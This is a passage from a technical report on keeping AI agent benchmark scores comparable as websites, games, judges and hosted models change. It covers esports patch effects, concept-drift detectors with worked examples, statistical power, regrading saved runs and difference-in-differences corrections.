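On average, these patches weakened overall the characters behind 33% of a team's earlier picks and strengthened those behind 8%. In a typical year, the share of weakened picks was 23 percentage points higher for the most affected team than for the least affected. Among the tenth of characters that teams picked and banned most, the patches weakened 52% and strengthened 1%. Among the bottom eight tenths, they weakened 6% and strengthened 23%.

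When a patch favoured a team's usual characters, opponents also banned those characters more often, which left the team fewer chances to benefit. The third of teams with the most to gain faced 0.22 such bans per game, compared with the 0.10 Kwak expected from other games at the same championship.

The effect of patch exposure on winning is unclear. A team whose exposure was one standard deviation more favourable won about 1.3 percentage points more often, but the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to +3.7 points. With 1,097 games, the analysis could reliably detect only effects of about 3.4 points or more, and a smaller effect could still matter to a team in a close final. The exposure measure leaves out changes to items and to the game's general systems because independent coders often disagreed about whom those changes helped.

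### How quickly predictions go out of date

Researchers also train models to predict matches, and a patch can make these models less accurate. Cook and colleagues warn that after a patch, neither archives of old matches nor systems trained on them still represent the game. In *Beyond the Meta*, Pedrassoli Chitayat, Block and colleagues (2023) sort changes by their effect on a trained model. A breaking change stops the model from producing any output until someone alters its structure. An impactful change leaves it running but makes its predictions worse. An unimpactful change makes no real difference. A breaking change is obvious, but researchers have to test the model to tell the other two apart.

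When a patch breaks a model, the cause is often the way the model represents characters. Many models use an ID, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the character. A model built for four characters takes a list of four numbers, so it can't accept a fifth character. The ID also stays the same when a developer redesigns a character, for example by turning a healer into an attacker.

Pedrassoli Chitayat's team instead described each character by its abilities. They took the properties of every ability in Dota 2, such as how much it slows an opponent, from the data for each patch, and grouped similar abilities into 68 clusters. They then represented each character by how many abilities it has in each cluster. The same clusters can be used to describe a new character, and a character's counts change when it is redesigned.

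The team tested this on 61,254 professional matches by predicting the number of kills for each team. They trained on patches 7.27 to 7.31 and held back patch 7.32, which added a character, and patch 7.33, which added a new type of character. The results are AUC values, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

| What the model used | Unseen matches, patches 7.27–7.31 | Patch 7.32 | Patch 7.33 |
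|---|---|---|---|
| Match duration | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Duration and character IDs | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Duration and ability clusters | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The model with ability clusters kept its accuracy across both patches. But the experiment can't show how much accuracy a conventional model loses, because the one that used IDs was already at chance on the patches it had trained on. It usually predicted the same number of kills for both teams, which suggests that it never learned to use the IDs. The paper also doesn't explain how AUC, which is normally a measure for yes-or-no predictions, applies to a number of kills.

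*Drafting for the Players* (Segan, Pysher and Lipson, 2026) measured how much accuracy a prediction model lost as Heroes of the Storm changed. The basic model predicts the winner from the characters, the map and the players' skill tier. A current version was right in 56.84% of 60,500 games, and a version about a year out of date was right in 55.62%. A coin flip gets 50%, so the older version had lost 1.22 of the current version's 6.84-point advantage over chance, or 18%. All the characters had existed a year earlier, with thousands of recorded games each, so the loss came from changes in how existing characters performed.

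Patches explain much of the change in characters' win rates, but not all of it. Corrected for luck, the correlation between win rates a year apart was 0.91 for characters that the developer had left alone and 0.75 to 0.80 for characters it had changed at least twice. Since 0.91 is still below 1, a character's value can drift even if its own rules stay the same.

A single patch may barely change a model's measured accuracy. Segan and colleagues froze their model before patch 2.57 was released, and on that patch it was right 57.22% of the time, almost the same as the 57.19% it had scored in the spring. However, the patch also introduced a character that the model couldn't represent, and the 57.22% excludes the 7,341 games with that character, about 8% of the total.

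They also replayed 2.8 years of updates to compare ways of maintaining the model. Without maintenance, it was on average 1.00 percentage point less accurate than a model retrained after every game version. Giving the old model fresh statistics on each character recovered 0.36 percentage points. Retraining it every three versions, with fresh statistics in between, recovered all but 0.02 percentage points. An up-to-date description of the game therefore helped, as in Pedrassoli Chitayat's experiment, but recovering most of the loss required retraining the model on how those descriptions relate to winning.

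Data on individual players went out of date much faster. Adding each player's record raised accuracy by 5.91 points, but using week-old records lost 1.16 of those points, and using year-old records lost 4.36. About three quarters of the loss from year-old records came from players who were missing from them or were using a character they had not played before, so the rapid decline doesn't mean that people's skill changes within a week.

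### How long recovery takes

Recent studies have measured effects related to how long players need to recover after a patch, but not the recovery time itself. *Too much Patching?* (Liu and Samiee, 2025) analysed Dota 2 player and viewer numbers from 2013 to 2024. Viewer numbers fell after a patch and later recovered. Major patches raised the number of players, while frequent minor ones lowered it. These figures describe interest in the game, and people can return long before they play as well as they used to.

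The championship patches that Kwak studied came out 5 to 21 days before the event. That may not be enough time to adapt, but the exposure measure doesn't include the practice a team would need.

Some evidence suggests that players do worse at first when they have to switch characters. In Heroes of the Storm, experienced players using a character for the first time do about 7 percentage points worse than the basic model predicts. When an opponent bans a player's best character, or someone else takes it first, the player does about 2 points worse than predicted. Players who give up a favourite character that a patch has weakened may see a similar drop, and League of Legends also rewards players who specialise, according to *Change is Hard*. Neither source shows how quickly players recover with practice.

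The average win rate never changes, so a study of recovery could instead compare players whose usual characters had changed with players whose characters had not, week by week. The gap between the groups might still never close after a nerf, because the character would remain weaker even once its players had fully adapted.

### What carries over to AI agents

Evidence from games shows that a patch affects players differently depending on what they rely on, and a website redesign probably affects agents in the same way. This is a reason to distrust any correction that moves every agent's score by the same amount, such as the 67% estimate in the January and July example.

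Testers could adapt Kwak's formula to identify the agents most at risk from an update. Saved runs show how often each agent used a particular menu, page or API call, and testers could combine those frequencies with a list of what had changed. They still would not know how many points to add back to an agent's score, since even ten championships were too few to establish a link between exposure to a patch and winning.

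Nerfs also mainly target whatever is popular. Most website redesigns don't target a particular kind of visitor, but CAPTCHAs target automated ones, and they may have the greatest effect on agents that most resemble bots the site owner has already noticed.

Indirect effects matter when testers choose tasks to compare across dates, because a task's difficulty can change even if its own page does not. If a search engine starts to return better results, tasks on many other websites become easier, just as Lucian won more often after an update to the mages.

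A person may recover from a patch by practising, but an agent with a fixed model and scaffold, and no memory between runs, does not. If a website redesign lowers the agent's score, the score will stay down until the site changes again or the developers update the agent, and any recovery after an update belongs to a new agent. In a multiplayer game, an unchanged agent can lose ground from week to week under a single patch because its opponents keep learning. A tester who recorded only the patch number would treat results from the first and tenth weeks as coming from the same environment version, although the agent had faced different strategies.

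## Detecting and classifying a change with concept-drift methods

Websites don't publish patch notes, so testers have to infer from their own results that something has changed, and roughly when. Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem, called concept drift, for decades. For example, spammers change their habits while a spam filter is in use, and its operators need to notice when it starts making more mistakes. Researchers have developed tests that monitor a stream of results and flag shifts.

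### Changes in the inputs and changes in the right answers

A predictive model receives an input x and tries to produce the right output y. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define a concept as the joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and right output. Concept drift has occurred between times t and u if

P_t(x, y) ≠ P_u(x, y)

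Since P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), the change can be in either factor. P(x) describes how often each kind of input turns up, and P(y | x) describes which output is right for a given input. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls a change in P(x) virtual drift and a change in P(y | x) real drift. It gives the example of a filter that picks out property news for a reader looking for a flat. If a new editor changes the site's writing style, the inputs change but the right answers don't. If the reader buys a flat and starts planning a holiday, the same articles arrive but P(y | x) changes, because the reader now wants the ones about holiday homes.

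In an agent test, we can treat the wording of a task as x and a response that completes it as y. A new mix of tasks then changes P(x). A changed workflow changes P(y | x), because the clicks that used to cancel an order no longer cancel it. A changed judge has the same effect on the records, since one response can count as a success in March and a failure in April while the site stays the same. (If x also included the pages the agent sees, a redesign would change P(x) as well. The wording is the more useful choice because it is the part that testers control.)

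"Virtual" drift can move a score just as much as real drift. An unchanged agent's expected score is

score = Σ P(x) × s(x)

where s(x) is its chance of success on task x. Suppose the agent completes 50% of short tasks and 20% of long ones, and 60% of the tasks are short. It scores 38%. If the maintainers replace expired tasks and only 40% of the new list is short, the score falls to 32%. A redesign that cut its success on short tasks from 50% to 40%, with the original list, would also produce 32%. The total doesn't distinguish the two cases, but the results for short and long tasks separately do.

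Drift may also affect only some inputs, which Webb and colleagues call subconcept drift. Their example is a new form of fraud, which changes the right answer for only some transactions. On a benchmark that covers many websites, a redesign of one site is subconcept drift, while a new judge can affect every task.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

The timing of a change affects how testers should correct for it. Sudden drift replaces one concept with another almost at once, as when a site launches a redesign overnight, a developer releases a game patch or a testing team switches judges. If testers know the date of the change, they can cleanly separate results from the old and new versions of the environment.

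Gradual drift has no such date. Sometimes the old and new concepts alternate, and the new one becomes more common. Webb and colleagues call this probabilistic drift and write it as

P_t = (1 − f_t) × P_old + f_t × P_new

with f_t rising from 0 to 1. A site that shows a new checkout page to 10% of visitors, then half, then everyone, fits this formula. If an agent completes 40% of tasks on the old page and 28% on the new one, its score halfway through will be about 34%, a success rate it has on neither page. Drift can also pass through intermediate states, for instance when a site makes its bot detection a little stricter every month.

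In recurring drift, an earlier concept returns. Hotels fill up every summer, so a booking task may be harder in July than in January and easy again the next winter. If testers treat the July drop in scores as permanent and add points to every later score to compensate, the winter scores will be too high. A very short change is called a "blip". Webb and colleagues give the example of Cyber Monday sales, and a day-long outage on a live benchmark is similar.

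### The Page-Hinkley test

The three detectors below process a series of numbers in order. For an agent test, the natural series is a reference agent's results, with 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, or its number of failures in each round of testing.

The Page-Hinkley test adds up how far each new result lies above the average so far:

m_t = m_(t−1) + (x_t − x̄_t − δ), starting from m_0 = 0

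PH_t = m_t − min(m_1, …, m_t)

Here x_t is the latest result and x̄_t is the mean of all results up to and including it. The allowance δ stops small fluctuations from accumulating. The test raises an alarm when PH_t exceeds a threshold λ. Because the formula subtracts the lowest value of m so far, a long period with few failures does not cancel out a later rise in failures. This version detects a rise in failures, and a mirrored version detects a fall.

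Suppose an unchanged agent attempts the same 100 tasks on a shopping site every week, and the owner redesigns the site after week 6. In this invented series, the average number of failures rises from 60 to 72. With δ = 2 and λ = 20, the test runs as follows:

| Week | Failures | Mean so far | Failures − mean − 2 | PH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 61.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 57 | 59.0 | −4.0 | 0 |
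| 3 | 64 | 60.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 60 | 60.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 55 | 59.4 | −6.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 63 | 60.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 73 | 61.9 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| 8 | 69 | 62.8 | 4.3 | 14.4 |
| 9 | 75 | 64.1 | 8.9 | **23.3** |
| 10 | 71 | 64.8 | 4.2 | 27.5 |

The test raises the alarm in week 9, the third round after the redesign. Because m was lowest in week 5, the test dates the start of the change to week 6, one week too early.

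A threshold of λ = 10 would have caught the change in week 7, but it would also cause more false alarms. If each week's count varies by about 4.9 through chance alone, as it would for 100 independent runs, a standard approximation for tests of this kind gives a false alarm about every 30 weeks with λ = 10 and every 200 weeks with λ = 20. The right threshold therefore depends on how much the results vary when nothing has changed. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that the concept-drift literature hardly discusses this variation.

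Default settings can be a poor fit for the same reason. CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, sets δ to 0.005 and λ to 50. On a series of zeros and ones, a rise in the failure rate from 60% to 72% adds at most about 0.115 per run, on average, to the test's running sum, so an alarm would take more than 430 runs. In the example in CapyMOA's documentation, the average jumps much further, from 0.5 to 5.5 at position 999. The test detects the change at position 1014 but raises a false alarm at 1685.

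### The Drift Detection Method and ADWIN

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, comes from Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*. After i runs it calculates the overall failure rate p_i and its standard deviation:

s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i) / i)

It stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest. After at least 30 runs, it issues a warning or declares a drift under these conditions:

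warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

drift: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

If we apply DDM at the end of each week in the example, p_i + s_i is lowest in week 5, with p_min = 0.594 and s_min = 0.022. That puts the warning level at 0.638 and the drift level at 0.660. p_i + s_i reaches 0.645 in week 8, which triggers a warning, and 0.663 in week 10, which triggers the drift alarm. DDM is slower here than the Page-Hinkley test because p_i still includes all the runs from before the redesign.

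DDM also assumes that the system is learning, so its failure rate falls as long as the environment stays the same. A reference agent doesn't learn, so its lowest failure rate is partly luck, and later results will tend to look worse by comparison.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs no fixed baseline. It keeps a window of recent results and tries different ways of splitting it into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. It discards the older part if the two averages differ by more than

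ε = √(ln(4n/d) / (2m)), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

A smaller value of d gives fewer false alarms, and Gama and colleagues' survey suggests 0.2. By week 10 of the example there are 600 runs from before the redesign and 400 from after it, so m is 240 and ε is 14.4 percentage points. The actual difference is 12 points, and ADWIN does not react. If the failure rate stayed at 72%, it would do so in week 15. (The survey prints m at twice this value, which would bring the alarm forward to week 9. However, the inequality behind the test only supports the stricter version.)

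This formula is strict because it allows for any distribution of results between 0 and 1. ADWIN's inventors also gave a version that accounts for the measured variance. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) applied five detectors to long conversations with language models. The original ADWIN code, which left out the variance term, never raised an alarm.

### How large a change has to be

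Detectors can't get around the noise in a small test. Suppose an agent attempts 300 tasks in January and 300 in July, and succeeds on about half. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/300 + 0.25/300) = 4.1 percentage points

and the difference has to be about 1.96 × 4.1 = 8 points to be significant at the 5% level. A true change of exactly 8 points would pass this test only about half the time. For a four-in-five chance of detection, the true change has to be about 11 points.

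Pairing the results by task lowers these figures. If both runs used the same 300 tasks, testers can ignore the tasks that had the same result both times. If b tasks went from success to failure and c went from failure to success, the score changes by (c − b)/300. The standard error of that change, assuming nothing has really changed, is √(b + c)/300. With 30 changed results, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a difference of about 3.6 points is significant at the 5% level. If 21 of those results were losses and 9 were gains, the score would fall by 4 points, with a p-value of 0.04. Without pairing, the same drop would have a p-value of about 0.33.

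The benefit of pairing depends on how consistent the agent is. With 60 changed results, the difference has to be about 5 points. If success on a task in January doesn't predict success in July, about 150 results will change and the difference has to be 8 points again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons for language models generally.

Repeating each task also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that variation between a model's answers to the same question typically exceeds the variation from the choice of questions. On a test with 164 questions, pairing the results and averaging several answers per question cut the standard error from 4% to between 1% and 2%. But ten runs of 30 tasks are not equivalent to one run of 300 different tasks. *evalci* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors that account for such repetition can be more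 than three times as large as those usually reported. Tasks on a single website raise a similar problem because one redesign can change all their results.

Şenol derived a formula for the smallest drop that a detector can reliably find by comparing the average of n independent results with a known baseline:

drop ≥ (z_(1−α) × σ₀ + z_β × σ₁) / √n

Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm, β is the desired chance of detection, and z gives the corresponding points on the normal curve. σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single result before and after the change. With an initial success rate of 80%, 20 results, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points. Checking the results 67 times while keeping the total chance of a false alarm at 5% raises this minimum to 38 points.

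The experiments with language models were similarly discouraging. The models had to keep track of things such as a budget or a warehouse's stock in 100-turn dialogues, and Şenol changed the difficulty of the questions at scheduled turns. The models received a correct summary of the situation each time, so earlier mistakes didn't build up. CUSUM, a relative of the Page-Hinkley test, was run on accuracy and detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama-3 70B and in 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. Detection was poor partly because the set-up didn't allow an alarm before turn 40, even though some changes came at turn 34.

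In simulations, pooling dialogues lowered the smallest drop that could be reliably detected from about 50 points with one dialogue to 20 with six and 10 with 18. An agent tester can pool tasks in the same way, although pooling across sites may hide a change that affects only one site.

### What an alarm leaves open

These methods were developed for a different purpose, to help the operator of a deployed model decide when to retrain it and which data to use. When DDM declares a drift, it discards the data from before the warning and trains a new model on the data that came after. Gama, Medas and colleagues tried this on Australian electricity prices, predicting whether the price would be above or below its recent average. A model trained on all the earlier data was wrong 18.7% of the time on the final day, and one trained on the data DDM selected was wrong 10.4% of the time. That matched the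 best result they found by trying many different starting dates for the training data. They got this result without knowing when the market had changed, or even whether it had.

People who test agents need to know what caused a change in results, because the correction depends on it. But a redesigned page, a broken judge and a rate limit can all produce the same sequence of failures.

An alarm doesn't give the size of the correction either. In the example, the Page-Hinkley statistic reached 23.3, but this is an accumulated total, not a loss of 23.3 points. The test suggests that the change came after week 5. Failures per 100 tasks were 10.6 higher in weeks 6 to 9 than in weeks 1 to 5, while the true average rise was 12. Although this estimate was too low, estimates from the same runs that set off an alarm tend to be too high, because extra failures due to chance make an alarm more likely.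 Using new runs after the alarm avoids this bias. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the reference agent, because a newer agent's performance may have dropped by a different amount.

Drift detectors are useful for finding changes in the environment only when the agent stays the same. If a new agent is tested every month, a detector can't distinguish a better model from an easier site, because both can trigger the same alarm. If agents improve as fast as the site gets harder, the detector raises no alarm.

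### False alarms, slow drift and offsetting changes

Frequent testing creates false alarms. A team that tests 15 websites separately each week at the 5% level should expect about 39 false alarms a year. Runs on the same day also share network faults and busy servers, so their results are correlated. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on radio networks, reports that the Page-Hinkley test raised about ten times too many alarms when applied to individual, correlated measurements. The researchers instead applied the test to averages of 100 measurements and set the threshold using 20 recordings without any change. Weekly totals similarly combine correlated agent runs into a single measurement.

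Testers can measure the false-alarm rate by running the same agent twice in the same week. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check, comparing two samples from one model, where the true difference is zero. But Şenol points out that a detector that raises no alarm in two unchanged series could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 78%. After 12 series without an alarm, the rate could still be 22%. By the same calculation, a team would need 59 series without an alarm to show that the rate is below 5%.

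A detector whose baseline moves with the data can miss slow drift. Suppose the site in the example had instead become harder by half a failure per 100 tasks every week. The running mean would rise too, so each week would add little to the Page-Hinkley total. Ignoring noise, the alarm would come in week 22, when the agent was failing 10.5 more tasks per 100 than at the start. A test that compared each week with week 1 would raise the alarm in week 14, after a rise of 6.5. Because that test relies on the first result throughout, the first round of a long series is worth repeating to get an accurate baseline.

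The baseline must also come from a stable period. When Şenol's models had to rely on the full conversation instead of a correct summary, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, before the detectors had a stable baseline.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If a site's new bot detection makes an agent fail 20 tasks while better menus help it pass 20 others, the total stays the same. Paired results can still show these changes. If about 30 of 300 results normally differ between two runs, the changes would raise that number to about 70. The path length, a measure from Webb and colleagues, adds up all the movements between two dates, so it can be large even when the start and end are the same. Results for each site also help if there are enough tasks per site.

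### Finding the cause

After an alarm, testers can check the agent, the judge and the environment separately. Recent work on language models offers tools for some of these checks.

If a reference agent's model runs on someone else's servers, the agent may have changed without its owner's knowledge. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this. The test sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (pieces of text). These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages and shuffles the samples at random to estimate how large a difference chance could produce. It can detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

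Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months. At six of the providers alone, they found 36 likely changes, an average of slightly more than one per service per year. The test doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and a detected change may have no effect on an agent's success. It also requires the probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, supplied them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by finding prompts for which two outputs are almost equally likely, so even a small change in the model alters how often each appears.

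Other monitors run the whole agent. A forum post by qwesr123, *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, reported that an independent tracker had found a statistically significant drop of about 4% in a month. The tracker runs Anthropic's coding agent on SWE-bench Pro, a fixed set of programming tasks, so changes to websites are an unlikely cause, but the drop could come from the model, the scaffold or the servers. Daily results don't help much to show when the drop began, because with 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, one day's score has a margin of error of about 14 points.

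Testers can also watch the environment directly. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) does this for agent skills, which are stored instructions for tasks such as installing a program or calling an API. It checks whether the web addresses, software versions and data formats that a skill relies on still hold. Its benchmark contains 107 real changes taken from software registries and changelogs, plus harmless edits that should not trigger an alarm. The method identifies what changed, which testers cannot learn from a series of scores, but it doesn't measure how many tasks the change affects. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, describes proactive drift detection as largely absent from current systems.

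Direct signals are also useful when grading is slow. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that tracking a model's error rate is impractical if the correct labels arrive late, as they do when people grade an agent's runs. Error pages, CAPTCHAs and the number of steps are available as soon as a run ends. But a signal that doesn't depend on correct labels can be misleading. In Şenol's dialogues, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% while the similarity between its repeated replies, a common sign of reliability, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

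Once testers have a likely cause, they can choose a correction:

| What changed | Type of drift | Evidence to look for | Suitable correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | Sudden change in P(x) | The total moves, but results on the retained tasks don't | Compare the shared tasks, or reweight the task types (importance weighting) |
| Some tasks became impossible | Sudden change in P(y given x) for those tasks | Every agent fails them from a certain date | Remove them from the scores at both dates |
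| Page layout or workflow | Sudden, or gradual during a rollout | Gains and losses cluster on one site | Run the old and new agents on today's site, or the new agent on a copy of the old site |
| Bot detection became stricter | Gradual change in P(y given x) | More CAPTCHAs, and a slow decline from the first round | Rerun a reference agent regularly |
| Judge, or its stored answers | Change in which responses count as right | The same saved runs receive different grades | Regrade the saved runs from both dates with one judge and the evidence from the time of each run |
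| Seasonal demand | Recurring | The change reverses at about the same time each year | Compare agents in the same week or season, with no permanent adjustment |
| Temporary outage | Blip | Failures cluster on one day | Repeat the affected runs |
| Reference agent's hosted model | None in the environment | A check of the model shows a change, and other unchanged agents are unaffected | Start a new reference series |
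| Game rules or opponents' strategies | Sudden after a patch, then often gradual | Results change against particular opponents | Rate the agents from their matches, separating patches and periods |
| Whole benchmark version | Often both P(x) and P(y given x) | Tasks, rules and scores all change together | Link the versions through anchors |

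## Rerunning unchanged agents and regrading saved runs

Two of the corrections in that table use an old agent and the records of its runs, both of which a testing team can keep. Rerunning the agent shows the combined effect of changes in the website and the judge. Regrading its saved runs shows only the effect of changes in the judge and in the live pages that the judge consults.

Suppose that the team in the January and July example had also replaced its judge model before the old agent's score fell from 40% to 28%. The team now gives July's judge the January runs, along with copies of the pages that January's judge saw, and the score comes out at 36%:

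28 − 40 = (36 − 40) + (28 − 36) = −4 − 8

The new judge is stricter, which accounts for 4 of the 12 points. The other 8 come from the site. If January's judge still exists, the team can check this split by using it to grade July's runs. The score should be about 32%. A very different score would mean that the gap between the two judges' scores is larger for one set of runs than for the other.

Regrading only works if the team saved enough evidence. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, two AI judges re-examined 150 recorded failures. When the researchers took away the screenshots, one judge changed 12 of its verdicts and the other changed 13. The number of runs they found that the benchmark had wrongly failed dropped from 14 to 8 for the first judge and from 10 to 6 for the second. Screenshots may not be enough either. In *RMSWeb*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at successful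 runs that one benchmark's own judge had marked as failures. In about 42% of them, the screenshots didn't show the success, but the page's underlying code, which the agent had also read, did.

Judges that don't depend on the live web can be very stable. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) regraded 1,929 saved code patches by rerunning the benchmark's tests on each patch six times in fixed containers. Only 23 of the archived verdicts (1.2%) differed from all six new ones, and the choice of best agent stayed the same.

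### The difference-in-differences correction

The old agent's loss can also serve to estimate the missing cell, the new agent's score on January's site. Economists call the method difference-in-differences. If one state raises its minimum wage and another doesn't, they use the change in the second state to estimate what would have happened in the first without the rise. The method depends on an assumption called parallel trends, which for agents says that the site's changes moved both scores by the same amount:

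S(new, July) − S(new, January) = S(old, July) − S(old, January)

Rearranging gives the missing score:

S(new, January) = S(new, July) + S(old, January) − S(old, July) = 55 + 40 − 28 = 67%

*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) sets out the standard design, in which economists observe four averages and use the parallel trends assumption to estimate a fifth. Our testers have only three averages and use the assumption to estimate the fourth. Economists often check whether the two groups were already moving in parallel in earlier years, but the testers can't, because the new agent has no earlier scores.

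In percentage points, the assumption means that the new agent's lead didn't change, so the corrected lead is again 27 points. The correction gives a forecaster a point to plot but no new evidence about how much better the new agent is.

The estimate is also noisier than the scores it comes from. If each of 100 tasks is run once and the runs are independent, the 67% has a standard error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.7 for the lead within July. An unchanged agent's results can vary a good deal between runs. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) reports seven runs of one fixed agent on 18 questions, graded by the same judge. The agent met between 105 and 123 of the 149 grading criteria, a spread of 12 percentage points. Larger benchmarks can be steadier. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, the standard deviation across three rounds was between 0.6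 and 3.9 points for the eight agents, and their ranking barely changed.

Testers should therefore run a reference agent several times on each date, especially in January, because they can't add more January runs once the site has changed.

### Percentages or logits

"The same amount" can mean the same number of percentage points or the same distance on another scale, usually the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Changing every agent's logit by the same amount multiplies each agent's odds of success by the same factor.

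In the example, the old agent's odds fell from 40/60, or 0.667, in January to 28/72, or 0.389, in July, so its January odds were 1.71 times its July odds. The new agent's odds in July were 55/45, or 1.22. Multiplying by 1.71 gives 2.10, which corresponds to a January score of 2.10/3.10, or about 68%.

This is almost the same as the 67% from percentages, but only because the two agents' scores were at similar distances from 50%. The old agent moved between 28% and 40%, and the new one between 55% and about 67%. Logits stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, symmetrically around 50%, so they stretched both changes by similar amounts.

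Suppose the old agent scored 40% in January and 20% in July, and the new agent scored 80% in July. Adding the lost 20 points to the new agent's score gives 100% on January's site. In odds, the old agent fell from 0.667 to 0.25, a factor of 2.67. Multiplying the new agent's odds of 4 by that factor gives 10.67, or a January score of about 91%.

| Assumed effect of the site's changes | Old 40% → 28%, new 55% in July | Old 40% → 20%, new 80% in July |
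|---|---|---|
| Every agent loses the same number of points | 67% | 100% |
| Every agent's odds fall by the same factor | 68% | 91% |
| Every agent loses the same share of its successes | 79% | 160%, which is impossible |

The last row describes a site where some tasks have become impossible for every agent. If those tasks were representative of the full set, they would have to make up half of it to explain the old agent's loss in the second example. No agent could then score above 50% in July, so the new agent's 80% rules this explanation out.

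Percentages can also produce impossible scores. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) gives an example in which the control group's average rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other group starts at 0.7. Under parallel trends, the other group would reach 1.3, which is above the maximum of 1. Logits keep the prediction between 0% and 100%, but it can still be wrong. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) shows that using logits doesn't fix every violation of parallel trends.

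If parallel trends hold on one scale, they generally fail on another, as *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains for levels and logarithms. Roth and Sant'Anna prove that the assumption survives every rescaling of the individual outcomes essentially only if the groups are as good as randomly assigned, the outcomes don't change over time, or the population is a mixture of these two cases. This is less demanding for pass-or-fail results, because rescaling a single result just replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers. But the logit correction rescales the average, not the individual results, so their proof doesn't show that the choice of scale can be ignored here.

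How the site changed can help testers choose between percentages and logits. If a bot check blocks a few tasks that both agents used to complete, both lose the same number of points, and percentages are appropriate. If every page has become a little harder to use, logits are more plausible, since agents that almost always or almost never succeed would lose fewer points than those in between. If testers don't know which scale is correct, they can report both estimates, as *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) recommends. The paper points out that the gap between the two estimates is the error from using one scale when the other is correct. That error would be under 1 point in the first example and almost 9 points in the second.

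### Regrading and rerunning in EverydayBench

EverydayBench is a rare case of a live benchmark on which a team tried both controls. The mean score of the saved runs that Huang and colleagues regraded, which fell from 68.98% to 61.42% in 30 days, was already down to 63.01% after 20. (These are average marks for quality, not the pass rates on the leaderboard.)

The team ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, all in the Codex scaffold. Their scores showed no such decline when the judge graded each set of runs promptly. The scores changed little compared with the gaps between the agents, and the ranking by average score stayed the same. The agents' order on individual tasks was less stable, with 299 of 342 pairwise orderings (87.4%) the same both times.

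Regrading the saved runs changed only the grading date, while rerunning the agents also changed the date they acted. Only the regraded scores fell, which suggests that the saved answers had gone out of date, not that the tasks had become harder. Cited pages that had disappeared or started to block the judge may also have contributed to the drop, because the judge marks a claim as unverified if it can't open the cited page.

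A team that had only regraded its saved runs might have concluded that changes in the environment had lowered agents' scores by 7.6 points. If it had then added 7.6 points to the next agent's fresh score, it would have credited that agent with progress that never happened. Regrading against live pages measures how quickly answers expire, not the agent's ability. The speed of expiry matters to someone who acts on an agent's shopping advice a month later.

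Random variation in the judge is too small to explain the fall. With the evidence held fixed, five gradings of one complete set of runs ranged from 85.52% to 86.26%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The team also graded 50 saved runs five times each and compared three judges:

| Judge | Average standard deviation between gradings of the same run |
|---|---|
| One prompt asking for an overall mark | 4.51 points |
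| Task-specific marking scheme, in a single pass | 2.64 points |
| Full judge, with the marking scheme, automatic tests and checks of cited pages | 1.41 points |

A judge can give the same judgement every time and still be wrong. The judge agreed with human markers on the quality of the finished work about as well as they agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.628 against 0.642, where 1 is perfect agreement). It did somewhat worse than the humans on whether a page supported a claim (0.709 against 0.810). It caught 90.7% of the 472 errors the team had planted, but it also flagged 14 of the 120 claims the team had left unaltered.

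Huang and colleagues attribute the whole 7.6-point fall to changes on the web. But the judge used GPT-5.4, a hosted model, and a silent update to it could have contributed to the fall, even with its randomness setting at zero. Regrading the original copies of the pages on day 30 would have shown whether it did. The test also lasted only a month, and it ran three agents in a single scaffold, which can't show how a redesign would affect other scaffolds.

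### When the reference agent disappears or changes

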